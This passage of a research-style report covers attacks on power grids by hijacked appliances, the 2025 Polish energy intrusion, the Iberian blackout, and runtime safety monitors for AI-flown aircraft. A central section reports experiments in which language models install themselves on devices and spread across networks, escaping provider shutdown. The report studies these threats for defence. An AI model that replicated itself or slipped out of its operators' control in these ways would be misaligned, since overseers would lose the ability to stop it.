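and set the threshold at twice the line's rated current. A line at three times its rating would disconnect in about 0.9 seconds, and one at 2.2 times its rating in about 3.7. At one and a half times its rating, it would never disconnect. That is a generous assumption, since a sagging line can touch a tree and fail without any action by a relay. The two studies thus made nearly opposite assumptions about moderate overloads, and a real grid may behave like neither.

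Huang and colleagues also doubted that the Polish model met the N-1 rule, which requires grid operators to keep the system working after the loss of any single component. Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve in case two nuclear units fail together, while 1% of its peak demand was only about 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues concluded that a grid that collapses after a 1% rise was already breaking the rule. Soltan and colleagues had argued that the rule offers less protection than it seems to, because extra demand across a whole country loads the lines differently than losing one power station does. Both points can be true, but the rule makes an 86% outage from a 1% rise implausible on a well-run grid.

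In their reply, Huang and colleagues did not test the attacks that did the most damage per appliance. These attacks either raised demand in some places and lowered it in others, or overloaded a line between two neighbouring grids. Both kinds of attack depend on where the appliances are, and the reply left attacks on a specific area to later work.

In one of their tests, the grid also came closer to failure than their summary suggests. The attacker first raised demand by 10%, waited for the relays to shed load, then cut demand by almost twice as much. Frequency settled near 61.7 Hz, just below the level at which generators disconnect immediately. The simulation showed no immediate loss of generators, but under their settings generators would also disconnect if frequency stayed above 61.6 Hz for 30 seconds, so the operators would still have had to bring it down quickly.

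### Electric cars, batteries and automatic demand control

Later research has looked at appliances that draw more power. *Public Plug-in Electric Vehicles + Grid Data* (2019) examines attacks through cars and public charging stations. Grid operators do not continuously monitor the cars or stations, so they might not be able to tell an attack from ordinary changes in demand, or know which part of the network to isolate. *Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids under COVID-19 Low-Inertia Conditions* (2022) adds that attackers can learn charging patterns from public information. If a home charger draws 7 kilowatts, the 10% attack on the large North American grid would take about 1.2 million cars, all plugged in but not already charging, instead of 8.2 million air conditioners.

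*Integrated Cyber-Physical Resiliency for Power Grids under IoT-Enabled Dynamic Botnet Attacks* (2024) models the spread of the malware and the physical attack together. The attacker tries to destabilise the grid while infecting as few devices as possible, and the defender can respond with software patches, new passwords and better intrusion detection. This is more realistic than assuming a fixed number of hijacked heaters, because it accounts for the effort of taking over many devices.

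Soltan, Huang and their colleagues considered attackers who control only appliances that consume power. Home batteries could make an attack stronger, because a battery that switches from charging at 5 kilowatts to supplying 5 kilowatts changes the balance between supply and demand by 10 kilowatts. Solar inverters, which convert the output of solar panels to alternating current, would let an attacker remove supply as well as add demand.

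An attacker might also take over a system that already controls thousands of appliances. In demand-response programmes, customers receive money or lower prices for using less power at busy times. Huang and colleagues wrote in 2019 that these programmes mostly involved large customers and often worked by telephone. They added that companies with direct remote control of homes would give attackers more opportunities. If a learned agent sets the schedules, an attacker could manipulate the appliances by feeding it a false price or weather forecast instead of stealing a password. About 540,000 water heaters switching on together would use up the 2,700 megawatts that Texas holds in reserve. An ordinary software error could also switch them all on at once if the same agent ran all of them.

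### The attack on Polish energy sites

On 29 December 2025, during cold, snowy weather, attackers damaged equipment at no fewer than 30 wind and solar farms in Poland, without using household appliances. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team, explains that each farm feeds its power into the grid through an unstaffed substation, which the local grid operator monitors and controls remotely.

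Every affected site had an internet-facing gateway for remote maintenance that required only a password. Devices behind the gateway had factory-set passwords. At most of the farms, the attackers loaded corrupted software onto the controller that linked the substation to the operator, and the controller restarted endlessly. Newer versions could check the software's digital signature first, but nobody had switched that feature on.

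The operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating because their turbines and solar panels could run without outside instructions. The attackers had enough access that they might have been able to interrupt generation too. Analyses found that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. The attack is evidence that many small sites are poorly secured, but not that attacks on them can bring down a national grid.

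The same day, attackers tried to erase the computers of a large plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, but security software detected the malware and blocked it. An attack on a smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents, was not blocked. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the attackers' route from one of the wind farms. They moved from the farm's gateway to its mobile router, and from there into a private mobile data network that the grid operator used to communicate with its sites. Any device on that network could connect to any other, including a controller at the smaller plant that still had its factory password.

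From that controller, the attackers reached the plant's operational technology (OT), the computers that control its physical equipment. At about 7 am, they stopped several industrial controllers and locked them with a password, which shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. At about 7:30, while the attackers were still in the network, staff began resetting the controllers and reloading their programs from backups. No customers lost heat or electricity.

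Human intervention worked here because a short loss of the turbine did not interrupt the heat supply, and the staff had backups that the attackers had not destroyed. However, the staff mistakenly blamed a contractor's engineers because maintenance was under way that day, and they reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew about the other sites. The plant could recover without knowing the cause, but the attackers might have struck again if nobody had investigated.

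The identity of the attackers is in dispute. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska blamed Static Tundra, a group that analysts link to Russia's Federal Security Service. The security companies ESET and Dragos attributed the attack with moderate confidence to a different group.

### Twenty-four seconds in Spain and Portugal

On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. In *28 April 2025 Blackout*, ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, summarises an inquiry by 49 experts and lists no attack among the causes. The blackout still shows how quickly a grid can collapse and how its automatic protection can contribute to the collapse.

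The trouble began with voltage, which can differ from place to place on the grid. It depends partly on reactive power, energy that moves back and forth between generators and the electric and magnetic fields around lines and machines. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power and raise the voltage, while other equipment absorbs it and lowers the voltage. Earlier that day, operators had damped a series of oscillations in the grid, but their measures also reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage.

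According to ENTSO-E's presentation *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the grid lost 355 megawatts of generation near Granada at 12:32:57, another 727 megawatts in Badajoz at 12:33:16, and another 928 megawatts in several provinces a second later. Generators that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rose further and more generators disconnected. At 12:33:19, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, and by 12:33:21 the alternating-current lines to France and Morocco had disconnected.

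That was 24 seconds after the first large loss. The three losses totaled 2,010 megawatts, less than 8% of the 25,638 megawatts of demand that Spain eventually lost, according to the trade site Digital Substation. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain.

Load shedding started automatically in both countries but could not stop the collapse. Load shedding compensates for too little generation, but the first problem here was excessive voltage. Disconnecting customers can raise the voltage further, because it lightens the load on the lines and removes equipment that absorbs reactive power.

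Spain had shunt reactors that could lower the voltage, but operators had to switch them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when the voltage was low. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use, and the operators could not connect the rest in time. Many wind and solar plants also absorbed reactive power only in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage, so they did not help when it rose.

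Some protection systems may have acted too early. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings differed from the requirements or did not suit the grid's needs. Spain allowed up to 435 kilovolts on its 400-kilovolt lines, leaving little margin below the level at which generators disconnect, while Portugal's limit was 420. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* describes one disconnection at a grid voltage of 435.4 kilovolts, though the loss of generation may already have affected that reading. The inquiry had not yet established the reason for that disconnection.

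These figures reveal a weakness in the reassuring simulations of 2019. Huang and colleagues assumed that generators would disconnect for high voltage only above 1.3 times the normal level (520 kilovolts on a 400-kilovolt line). In Spain, generators were disconnecting at roughly 1.09 times the normal level, though the voltage at a generator can differ from that on the line. The 2019 model could hardly have produced a cascade like the Spanish one. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that past blackouts have occurred when a protective device did not work as its operator expected. An attacker who suddenly switched off many appliances would also reduce the load on the lines, but the Spanish collapse does not show that hijacked appliances could cause a similar collapse.

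### Protection that needs no network

A relay measures the frequency, current or voltage at its own location and opens a switch when the reading crosses a fixed setting. It needs no connection to a control room and no approval. If an attacker sends the control room false readings that pass its error checks, a separate relay's measurements don't change. Engineers can inspect and test the relay's rule in advance because it consists of only a number and a delay.

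The rule can still do harm when the measurement is correct. A botnet of water heaters causes a real shortage, and the relays respond properly by cutting off customers. In the 10% attack on the large North American grid, the relays cut off about 4,100 megawatts of demand, equal to about 4 million homes using 1 kilowatt each. An attacker who wanted an outage would have succeeded, even though the relays prevented a much larger one. Repeating the attack could use up the remaining load shedding, which covers 25% of demand in Texas. But each round would disconnect some of the attacker's own appliances, so Huang and colleagues are unsure whether this would work.

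An attacker can also disable a relay that has a network connection. At two of the Polish sites, the attackers used a built-in account with a factory password to delete files from protection relays, which shut down and would not restart. The account would have been disabled if the installers had followed the manufacturer's recommendations. A relay that has to report to the operator does not need to accept new files over the same connection.

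This protection still depends on people, who must choose the settings before an emergency, check that every plant uses them and test whether the settings of neighbouring equipment work together. ENTSO-E recommends changes to protection settings and automatic defence plans that can handle fast changes in voltage. Soltan and colleagues want operators to include appliance attacks among the failures they plan for and to keep enough inertia and spare line capacity. *Protecting the Grid against IoT Botnets of High-Wattage Devices* (2018) offers a method for choosing each generator's output so that a sudden rise in demand does not overload the lines. All these measures cost money even when there is no attack.

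Appliance makers could build a similar safeguard into the appliances themselves. A simple timer in each water heater or car charger could delay every remote command to switch on or off by a random period of up to ten minutes. The 8,227 megawatts in the 10% attack would then arrive at about 14 megawatts a second, giving generators and operators time to respond. The delay would not prevent slower attacks that overload lines or raise costs. The timer would also have to be in a part of the appliance that remote software updates cannot change, or whoever hijacked the appliance could remove the delay.

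## Worms that use AI models to spread across household devices

The simulated attacks on power grids began with one attacker already controlling tens of thousands of appliances. Nobody could take over that many by hand, so attackers usually use a worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next without human help.

In 2016 a worm called Mirai spread through cameras, routers and video recorders, many of which still had their factory passwords. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis et al., 2017) found that the number of infected devices at first doubled about every 75 minutes. The people behind Mirai used the devices to flood other computers with traffic, which required many devices but little computing power from each. According to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, an attack on Sony's PlayStation Network also overwhelmed Dyn, a company whose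 servers tell browsers where to find websites. Many people in the United States and parts of Europe then could not reach Amazon, PayPal or Twitter.

### What a language model could add

An ordinary worm carries a fixed set of ways to get into a machine. WannaCry, which disrupted infrastructure in 150 countries in 2017, used a single flaw, so one patch could stop it. Mirai ran on devices with several kinds of processor, but Bailey told Engadget that a person had to do work for each new kind. A language model might do that work during the attack. It could examine an unfamiliar device, look for a weakness and try something else if the first attempt failed. Patching one flaw would then close only one of several routes into the device.

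How fast such a worm spreads and who can stop it depend on where the model runs. If the model runs on a rented server or through a commercial AI service, the provider can shut down the server or the account. If it runs on the hijacked devices, there is no central machine to shut down, but the model has to work on very weak hardware. A person can also use a model to write an ordinary worm, which then spreads without one.

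### Anthropic's tests with television boxes and emulated devices

On 12 October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a report on models that run on hijacked devices. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* details the experiments, which tested parts of such a worm separately.

In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B, a small model with 9 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model), had to get a language model running on hardware that nobody had prepared for it. It succeeded on eight of nine types of hardware, including small developer boards, Mac computers and data-centre processors. This is direct evidence that a small model can adapt to unfamiliar machines. But the task was to set up software, not to break into devices, and most of the hardware that Tom's Hardware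 lists is far more capable than a smart oven.

The team also bought 15 off-brand Android television boxes for about $55 each. The model it wanted to run on them, Gemma4-26B-A4B, is much too large for one box's 4 gigabytes of memory. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026) explains that the researchers therefore divided the model among all 15 boxes, with two layers on each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a 400-word page would take more than 20 minutes to generate.

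Based on this speed and the amount of text the models had needed to set themselves up, Anthropic estimated that preparing a new host would take 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma. Ordinary malware can start working within seconds on the kinds of device its author expected.

The third experiment tested how well an agent could spread across devices. The researchers created eight nodes in Google's cloud that imitated Android devices and started an agent on one of them. Using the model GLM-5.2, the agent reached all eight nodes in four of five trials and seven in the other. The nodes had no password protection, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on what would happen in the real world.

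GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, so it ran on a separate server throughout and did not itself spread. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each node. None of the other open-weight models tested (models anyone can download) completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. They could query a larger model for help but made no meaningful use of this option.

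Scripps News' *AI could soon spread through cheap smart devices, Anthropic warns* also reports that when copies inherited notes from earlier attempts, their success rate rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If the same happened on real devices, a worm would improve as it spread, whereas Mirai improved only when a person rewrote it.

### A worm in a mixed network

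Four months before Anthropic's report, Jonas Guan and five co-authors (2026) described a prototype worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that combined steps Anthropic later tested separately. Their network mixed Linux and Windows machines with IoT devices and had weaknesses common in company networks. The worm used an open-weight model running on machines inside the network, so there was no commercial service to cut off. It found and exploited different flaws as it spread, and patching one vulnerability would not stop it, according to the researchers' laboratory, CleverHans.

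Hijacked machines with graphics processors ran the model for the small devices, an expert told Live Science, so a camera without enough memory for a model could still take part in an attack. This avoids the slow pace of the television boxes, but only in a network that contains powerful computers. If staff disconnected those few computers, the cameras would presumably have nothing to direct them.

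The team ran the experiment in an isolated virtual network, and other researchers had not yet reviewed the paper when Live Science described it. According to Scientific American, the team also withheld the name of its model, a sensible precaution, but one that makes the result harder for others to check.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Palisade Research, 2026) comes closer to showing a small model that spreads itself. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, copied itself across four virtual machines on three continents, exploiting a different vulnerability each time. These virtual machines, which are simulated computers on servers, had enough capacity to hold the model, but a $55 television box does not.

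None of these experiments showed a small model spreading unaided across real household devices. In Anthropic's tests, only models too large for such devices could complete the whole sequence.

### Ordinary worms written with AI

AI can make a worm more dangerous even if the worm doesn't carry a model. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Halstead and Righetti (2026) ask how much damage people could do if AI helped them write worms that encrypt or destroy data. They estimate that the 2017 worms WannaCry and NotPetya caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage. Both used attack code that the US National Security Agency had developed and a group of hackers had leaked. Halstead and Righetti call such code an "elite exploit" because it works against widely used software and needs no action by the user. They conclude that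 it is by far the hardest part of a major worm to produce.

They and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong records. Respondents compared a scenario with no further AI progress to one in which AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months. By default, the second scenario assumed that anyone could download the models without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 was roughly three times as high in the second scenario. Median expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, reaching tens of billions of dollars.

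Each survey round had only 17 to 21 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti treat the results as order-of-magnitude estimates. The respondents had read an earlier version of the report, so their broad agreement with it is not fully independent evidence. The median expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031 and the median forecaster in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now consider both dates conservative, because models became much better at developing exploits after the survey, in 2026.

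The damage estimates do not apply to household devices. Exploits for these devices may also be easier to write than exploits for widely used software, because cheap devices lack the security teams that defend such software. Schneier told Scripps News that owners cannot patch many of these devices and have to replace them. A person with AI help might therefore need much less skill to write a worm for television boxes than one like WannaCry, and the worm would spread as fast as ordinary malware.

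### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic expects that by the end of 2026, a model with no more than about 30 billion parameters could match GLM-5.2's ability to replicate, if small models keep improving at their historical rate. It measured that rate with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. A general score may be a poor guide to how well a model can replicate. A small model that met the forecast would have shown only that it could spread between devices that have no passwords, and it would still need days to set itself up on each new host.

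No public report had confirmed the forecast by mid-November 2026. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes the nearest real event, in which Google's security analysts found an attack tool on an exposed server. The tool's agents turned newly released patches for web applications into attacks and launched them without human involvement. The tool attacked websites rather than household devices, and the report does not describe it copying itself. The report does suggest that attackers are automating the break-in, which Anthropic had made trivial in its test of spreading.

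Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates models for AI laboratories and governments, told Engadget he would have expected to worry about such worms around the summer of 2027. Bailey expects self-replicating models to appear eventually but doubts that Anthropic convincingly demonstrated the adaptability it describes. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026), Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois notes that nobody had independently verified the work. He thinks people who use AI to improve their attacks are the greater threat now.

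Sceptics also doubt that such a worm could obtain enough computing power. Anthropic used the example of Kimwolf, an ordinary botnet that infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand television boxes. That many boxes could host about 133,000 copies of Gemma, but together the copies would do only as much work as roughly 40 H100s, a processor common in data centres. The worm would therefore probably adapt slowly, but it might still do considerable harm, since Mirai disrupted much of the web without running any model.

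### Nine days or four hours

A worm that doubles at a steady rate grows according to

infected devices = starting number × 2^(time elapsed / doubling time)

Tom's Guide's *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices* quotes Anthropic as expecting "a doubling time of days". Three days is a reasonable example because it is close to the 71 hours that Gemma would take, at best, to set itself up on a new host. The table starts from 100 infected devices and compares this pace with Mirai's.

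| Infected devices | Doubling every 3 days | Doubling every 75 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 800 | 9 days | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| 100,000 | 30 days | 12.5 hours |
| 2 million | 43 days | 18 hours |

Real worms slow down as they run out of vulnerable devices, and Mirai never infected many more than 600,000. The last row still gives context for the sceptical estimate by Tom's Hardware that infecting two million devices would take AI agents 6,300 years of work, even at the fastest set-up speed. The copies would work at the same time, so the whole process could take weeks.

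Nine days is long enough for an internet provider to notice the problem, confirm it and contact customers. The worm's traffic would also be conspicuous. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* notes that each newly infected device might receive several gigabytes of model data. Householders will probably notice nothing, just as the owners of DJI's vacuums saw them cleaning normally, so the provider has to look for this traffic.

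When providers quarantined customers infected with Mirai, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% when nobody notified the customers, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. With quarantine, about a sixth of the remaining infections disappeared each day, assuming a constant rate. A worm that doubles every three days grows by 26% a day, but removal at that rate would reduce its growth to about 5% a day. After nine days, the original 100 infections would have become about 160 instead of 800.

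This calculation assumes that cleaned devices stay clean, which they might not if the flaw remains. But the real effect could be larger, because a quarantined device stops spreading the worm before anyone has cleaned it. Against a worm that doubles every 75 minutes, removing a sixth of the infections each day would make almost no difference.

Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid worm that uses ordinary code for routine work and an AI model only when something unexpected happens. Such a worm could spread quickly among familiar devices and slow down only when it met a new kind of device.

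Shutting down central servers works against some botnets. ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges* reports that Google recently did this to a botnet of more than 1.3 million television boxes, whose manufacturer had installed the malware. The malware remains on the boxes and can reinstall itself. A worm that carried its own model would have no central servers to shut down. If it instead used stolen accounts with an AI company, it would need those accounts to stay open. Help Net Security describes a botnet that made millions of requests to language models over about 24 hours before anyone revoked the stolen credentials. A worm spreading at Mirai's early pace could double in size 19 times in that period.

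### Automatic isolation and the devices it cuts off

When infections double every 75 minutes, the network has to respond before a person has investigated. A home router or the internet provider's equipment can cut off a device as soon as its traffic breaks a fixed rule, for example when a light bulb starts contacting thousands of unknown addresses. Engineers can test such a rule in advance because it is simple.

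Isolating a light bulb does little harm, but an internet provider often sees a home as a single connection, so quarantining the bulb may also cut off an internet phone or the alarm that an elderly person presses after a fall. If that person falls while the alarm is offline, the harm may become irreversible long before an engineer calls back. Isolating many heating controllers at once could also disturb electricity demand.

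Many mistakes would also happen at once, as the requests for help did in the San Francisco blackout. If a provider with two million customers introduces a rule that wrongly flags one home in a thousand as infected, it cuts off 2,000 homes at the same time. If 20 employees each need ten minutes to check and reconnect a home, the last household waits almost 17 hours. An attacker could get the same result by making healthy devices appear infected.

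Narrower isolation reduces these risks. A home router can cut off one device instead of the whole household, and it can leave that device its most important connection, such as a fall alarm's link to its monitoring centre. The infected device could still misuse that link, but it could not reach other homes directly. Manufacturers can help by making devices work without a network, so that an isolated thermostat follows its last schedule and a lock still opens with a key.

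People would still decide in advance which connections stay open, and they could review each isolation afterwards. But the router is a vulnerable place to keep the list of allowed connections, because Mirai infected routers too. If the worm has taken over the router, the provider has to isolate the home from outside, and a fall alarm needs a separate mobile connection to keep working.

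## An AI-flown fighter jet and the simple controller that can overrule it

A router can isolate an infected light bulb by applying a fixed rule to its traffic, without understanding the worm. The US Air Force relied on the same principle in September 2023, when machine-learning agents flew a modified F-16 in mock dogfights (air combat within visual range) against an F-16 with a human pilot. Nobody could fully explain how the agents chose their manoeuvres, so the Air Force set fixed limits on them and gave a separate system the power to take control of the aircraft.

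### What the agents controlled

The aircraft, the X-62A or VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 whose flight controls can imitate those of other aircraft. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the trials with the Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California. DARPA (2024) calls them the first flights in which AI algorithms flew an F-16 against a human-piloted one in this kind of combat.

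The agents learned from billions of simulated fights that rewarded good moves, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The simulations had no rule against overloading the aircraft's structure, so an agent could win with a turn that would have broken a real jet. Engineers added that rule before the live flights.

In the air, the agents steered the aircraft, but human operators locked onto the targets and the weapons were simulated. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds that VISTA did not yet use real-world combat sensors or face uncooperative opponents. The dogfights therefore tested whether an agent could manoeuvre safely near another aircraft, but not whether it could find an enemy trying to deceive it.

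The first AI flights, in December 2022, were against simulated adversaries. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that by September 2023 the programme had made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The agents began the dogfights with defensive manoeuvres, then attacked, and finally flew nose to nose with the other F-16. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet (about 610 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their combined closing speed, they were about 1.1 seconds from a collision. DARPA has kept the winners of the dogfights secret.

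### The limits around the agents

VISTA's main protection was a system of "safety trips" that predated the agents. Since the late 1990s, it has monitored more than 200 limits on the aircraft. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the situation still looks bad for a moment after a trip and then slowly improves. He said the school had not changed the trips because it was giving the aircraft to "completely unproven robots".

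Bainbridge warned that automation tends to hand control to a person at the worst moment. The safety trips reduce that problem by steadying the aircraft before the pilot has to fly it.

The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* describes the trips as part of the agents, but The Air Current describes them as part of the aircraft. Calspan (2022), which supports VISTA's operation, likewise writes that the aircraft itself can disengage the test system if it detects unsafe commands, and that the original flight computer stays in place. The location of the trips matters for security because engineers sometimes loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft, or after takeoff. An attacker who slipped in a false agent could leave out any limits built into the agent, but limits in a separate system would still apply.

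There was also a software layer between the agents and the aircraft, built by Johns Hopkins APL, a university laboratory. It included training rules and safety protocols. The Air Force reported no violations of the training rules during the campaign.

Safety pilots sat in the cockpit and could disconnect an agent at any time, but they never had to during the dogfights. They were better placed than most human supervisors in this report because they could feel the aircraft move, see the opponent through the canopy, and use a switch that did not depend on the agent. They still could not have been the main protection against a collision 1.1 seconds away.

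Even 21 flights without a takeover are weaker evidence than they sound, because they are compatible with a takeover rate of up to about 13% per flight, by the same calculation that gave 14% for twenty trials. That calculation assumes that every flight tested the same system, but the programmers changed the agents almost daily. A count of automatic trips would be more informative, because it would show how often the agents came close to a limit.

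### The Simplex design

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the general form of this arrangement in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). His design, called Simplex, pairs a complex controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that performs less well but that engineers can check thoroughly. A monitor tracks the state of the machine and selects which controller is in charge. Sha's examples included the Boeing 777, which had new flight control software and a simpler second controller based on the proven control laws of the 747.

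The monitor has to act before the machine is in danger, because by then the simple controller may be unable to save it. Engineers first work out the recovery region, the set of all states from which the simple controller can still bring the machine to safety. In each cycle, the monitor checks whether the machine would still be inside that region after one more command from the complex controller, and switches to the simple controller if it wouldn't.

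With this design, engineers need to verify only the monitor, the simple controller and the parts these depend on, such as sensors and brakes. The guarantee holds even if the complex controller is faulty or an attacker has replaced it. Similarly, VISTA's programmers could rewrite their agents every day because the safety trips stayed the same. Unlike a pure Simplex design, VISTA has a person as its last fallback.

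Ordinary F-16s already carry a related system that predicts when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, then rolls the wings level and pulls up. Flying an intact aircraft into the ground has been the leading cause of F-16 deaths, according to *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

### Control barrier functions

A Simplex monitor takes all control away at once, which is disruptive for a machine that often works close to its limits. Control barrier functions allow a smaller correction. The designer chooses a quantity h that is positive while the machine is safe and zero at the boundary, for example the distance to a wall. All states in which h is zero or more make up the safe set. The monitor then picks the command nearest to the one the agent wanted, among those that satisfy

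rate of change of h ≥ −k × h

where k is a constant. The rule lets the machine approach the boundary, but more and more slowly as it gets closer.

Suppose a cart's software can set its speed directly and k is 0.5 per second. The cart may approach the wall at up to 10 m/s when it is 20 metres away, 5 m/s at 10 metres and 1 m/s at 2 metres. If the agent commands 4 m/s towards the wall, the monitor allows the command at 10 metres and cuts it to 1 m/s at 2 metres. The monitor never changes a command that steers the cart away from the wall.

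Real machines cannot change speed instantly. At 30 metres, the rule allows 15 m/s, but a vehicle moving that fast would have to brake at 7.5 m/s² to keep following the rule. A vehicle that can brake at only 6 m/s² would immediately exceed the limit. The safe set must therefore contain only states from which the machine is physically able to stay safe, and that set is hard to calculate for a complicated machine such as an aircraft.

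Singletary and colleagues avoid calculating it in advance. Their system, Guardrails, repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre immediately, in this case a level turn of 180 degrees. The smallest clearance from any limit during that predicted turn is the current safety margin. Guardrails also does not search for the nearest safe command, which would take more computing. It mixes the two commands:

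command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

with λ = e^(−β × margin), where β sets how early the system intervenes. If β is 0.1, the backup manoeuvre supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 30, 37% at a margin of 10, and all of it at zero.

### A pilot who tried to break the limits

The team tested Guardrails on VISTA in September 2024, in 14 tests over five flights. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to violate the limits.

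| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limits, but the measured load exceeded them by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to fly through the ceiling, then the floor | The aircraft stayed inside, with some mild bouncing |
| Geofence | Flew at it, then tried to roll towards it | The aircraft turned and flew along the boundary |
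| Geofence, floor and load together | Made repeated attempts for ten minutes | The boundary and floor held, with slight overshoots in load |

Singletary and colleagues report a 100% success rate, evidently without counting the overshoots as failures. The overshoots came from a simplified model of how quickly the aircraft responds. The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and ignores wind. The mathematical guarantee applies to the aircraft only to the extent that the model matches it. The team suggests a better model of the response or a stricter limit on the command, so that an overshoot still stays below the real limit.

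The tests are good evidence that this kind of monitor can work on a real jet, and the team believes no one had run such tests on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft before. The tests don't show how the monitor would perform with an AI agent, which might push against the limits in ways a pilot would not think of. In an earlier simulation, *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) placed a similar monitor over a neural network flying a model of VISTA and tested it against an approaching aircraft. Singletary also runs 3Laws, a company that sells safety software for robots, so tests by an independent group would be useful.

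### The monitor's own sensors

A vehicle approaching a fixed obstacle shows what the guarantee depends on. Suppose that it travels at 15 m/s, brakes at 6 m/s² and needs 0.2 seconds before the brakes take hold. It can stop within

15 × 0.2 + 15² / (2 × 6) = 3 + 18.75 = 21.75 metres

so the monitor must brake when the obstacle is 21.75 metres away. If an attacker makes the distance sensor read 10 metres too long, the monitor still acts at a reading of 21.75 metres, but the obstacle is really 11.75 metres away. The vehicle covers 3 metres before the brakes take hold and has 8.75 metres left to slow down. Its speed at impact is

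√(15² − 2 × 6 × 8.75) = √120, or about 11 m/s

which is roughly 39 km/h. The monitor's program was correct throughout. The table compares this with other errors.

| Situation | True distance when the monitor acts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate reading, dry road | 21.75 m | Stops just at the obstacle |
| Reading 10 m too long | 11.75 m | Hits at 11 m/s |
| Accurate reading, but a wet road allows only 4 m/s² | 21.75 m | Hits at 8.7 m/s |
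| Reading 10 m too short | 31.75 m | Stops 10 m early |

The wet road does the same kind of harm as the simplified model of the jet. For VISTA, a false satellite position would shift the geofence by the size of the error, and Guardrails would keep the aircraft on the wrong side of the real boundary.

The simplest protection is a margin for error. A monitor that brakes at a reading of 31.75 metres can tolerate an error of 10 metres, though an error of 15 metres would still cause a crash. The margin can also cause needless braking in ordinary traffic. At 15 m/s, a driver who keeps two seconds behind the car ahead is 30 metres from it, so a monitor that treated that car as a fixed obstacle would brake constantly.

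Independent sensors allow a smaller margin. With two distance sensors, the monitor could always use the shorter reading. An attacker would have to lengthen both readings to cause a crash, but shorten only one to stop the vehicle. With three, the monitor can use the middle reading. If the sensors show 21, 22 and 32 metres, it acts on 22, and one false reading cannot push the result outside the range of the other two. As in navigation, the sensors must fail independently.

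### False alarms on demand

An attacker may want the monitor to act when nothing is wrong. A false obstacle 20 metres ahead makes the vehicle brake at full strength. A driver following one second behind, who takes 1.5 seconds to react, would hit it even with equally good brakes. Similarly, an attacker who could repeatedly trigger the monitor in an AI-flown jet would stop the agent from fighting without damaging the aircraft. Repeated false alarms may also lead operators to switch the monitor off, as some aircrews do with terrain alarms.

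Staged fallbacks reduce this problem by making the first response mild. The same vehicle can stop within 40.5 metres by braking at only 3 m/s², so the monitor could start braking gently at that distance and compare its sensors while the vehicle slows. If the monitor finds after one second of braking that the obstacle is false, the vehicle has lost 3 m/s and the driver behind has had time to react. If the obstacle is real and 10 metres closer than the first sensor showed, the monitor can switch to full braking after that second and stop the vehicle about 0.8 metres short of it, whereas a vehicle with a single-stage monitor would have hit it at 11 m/s.

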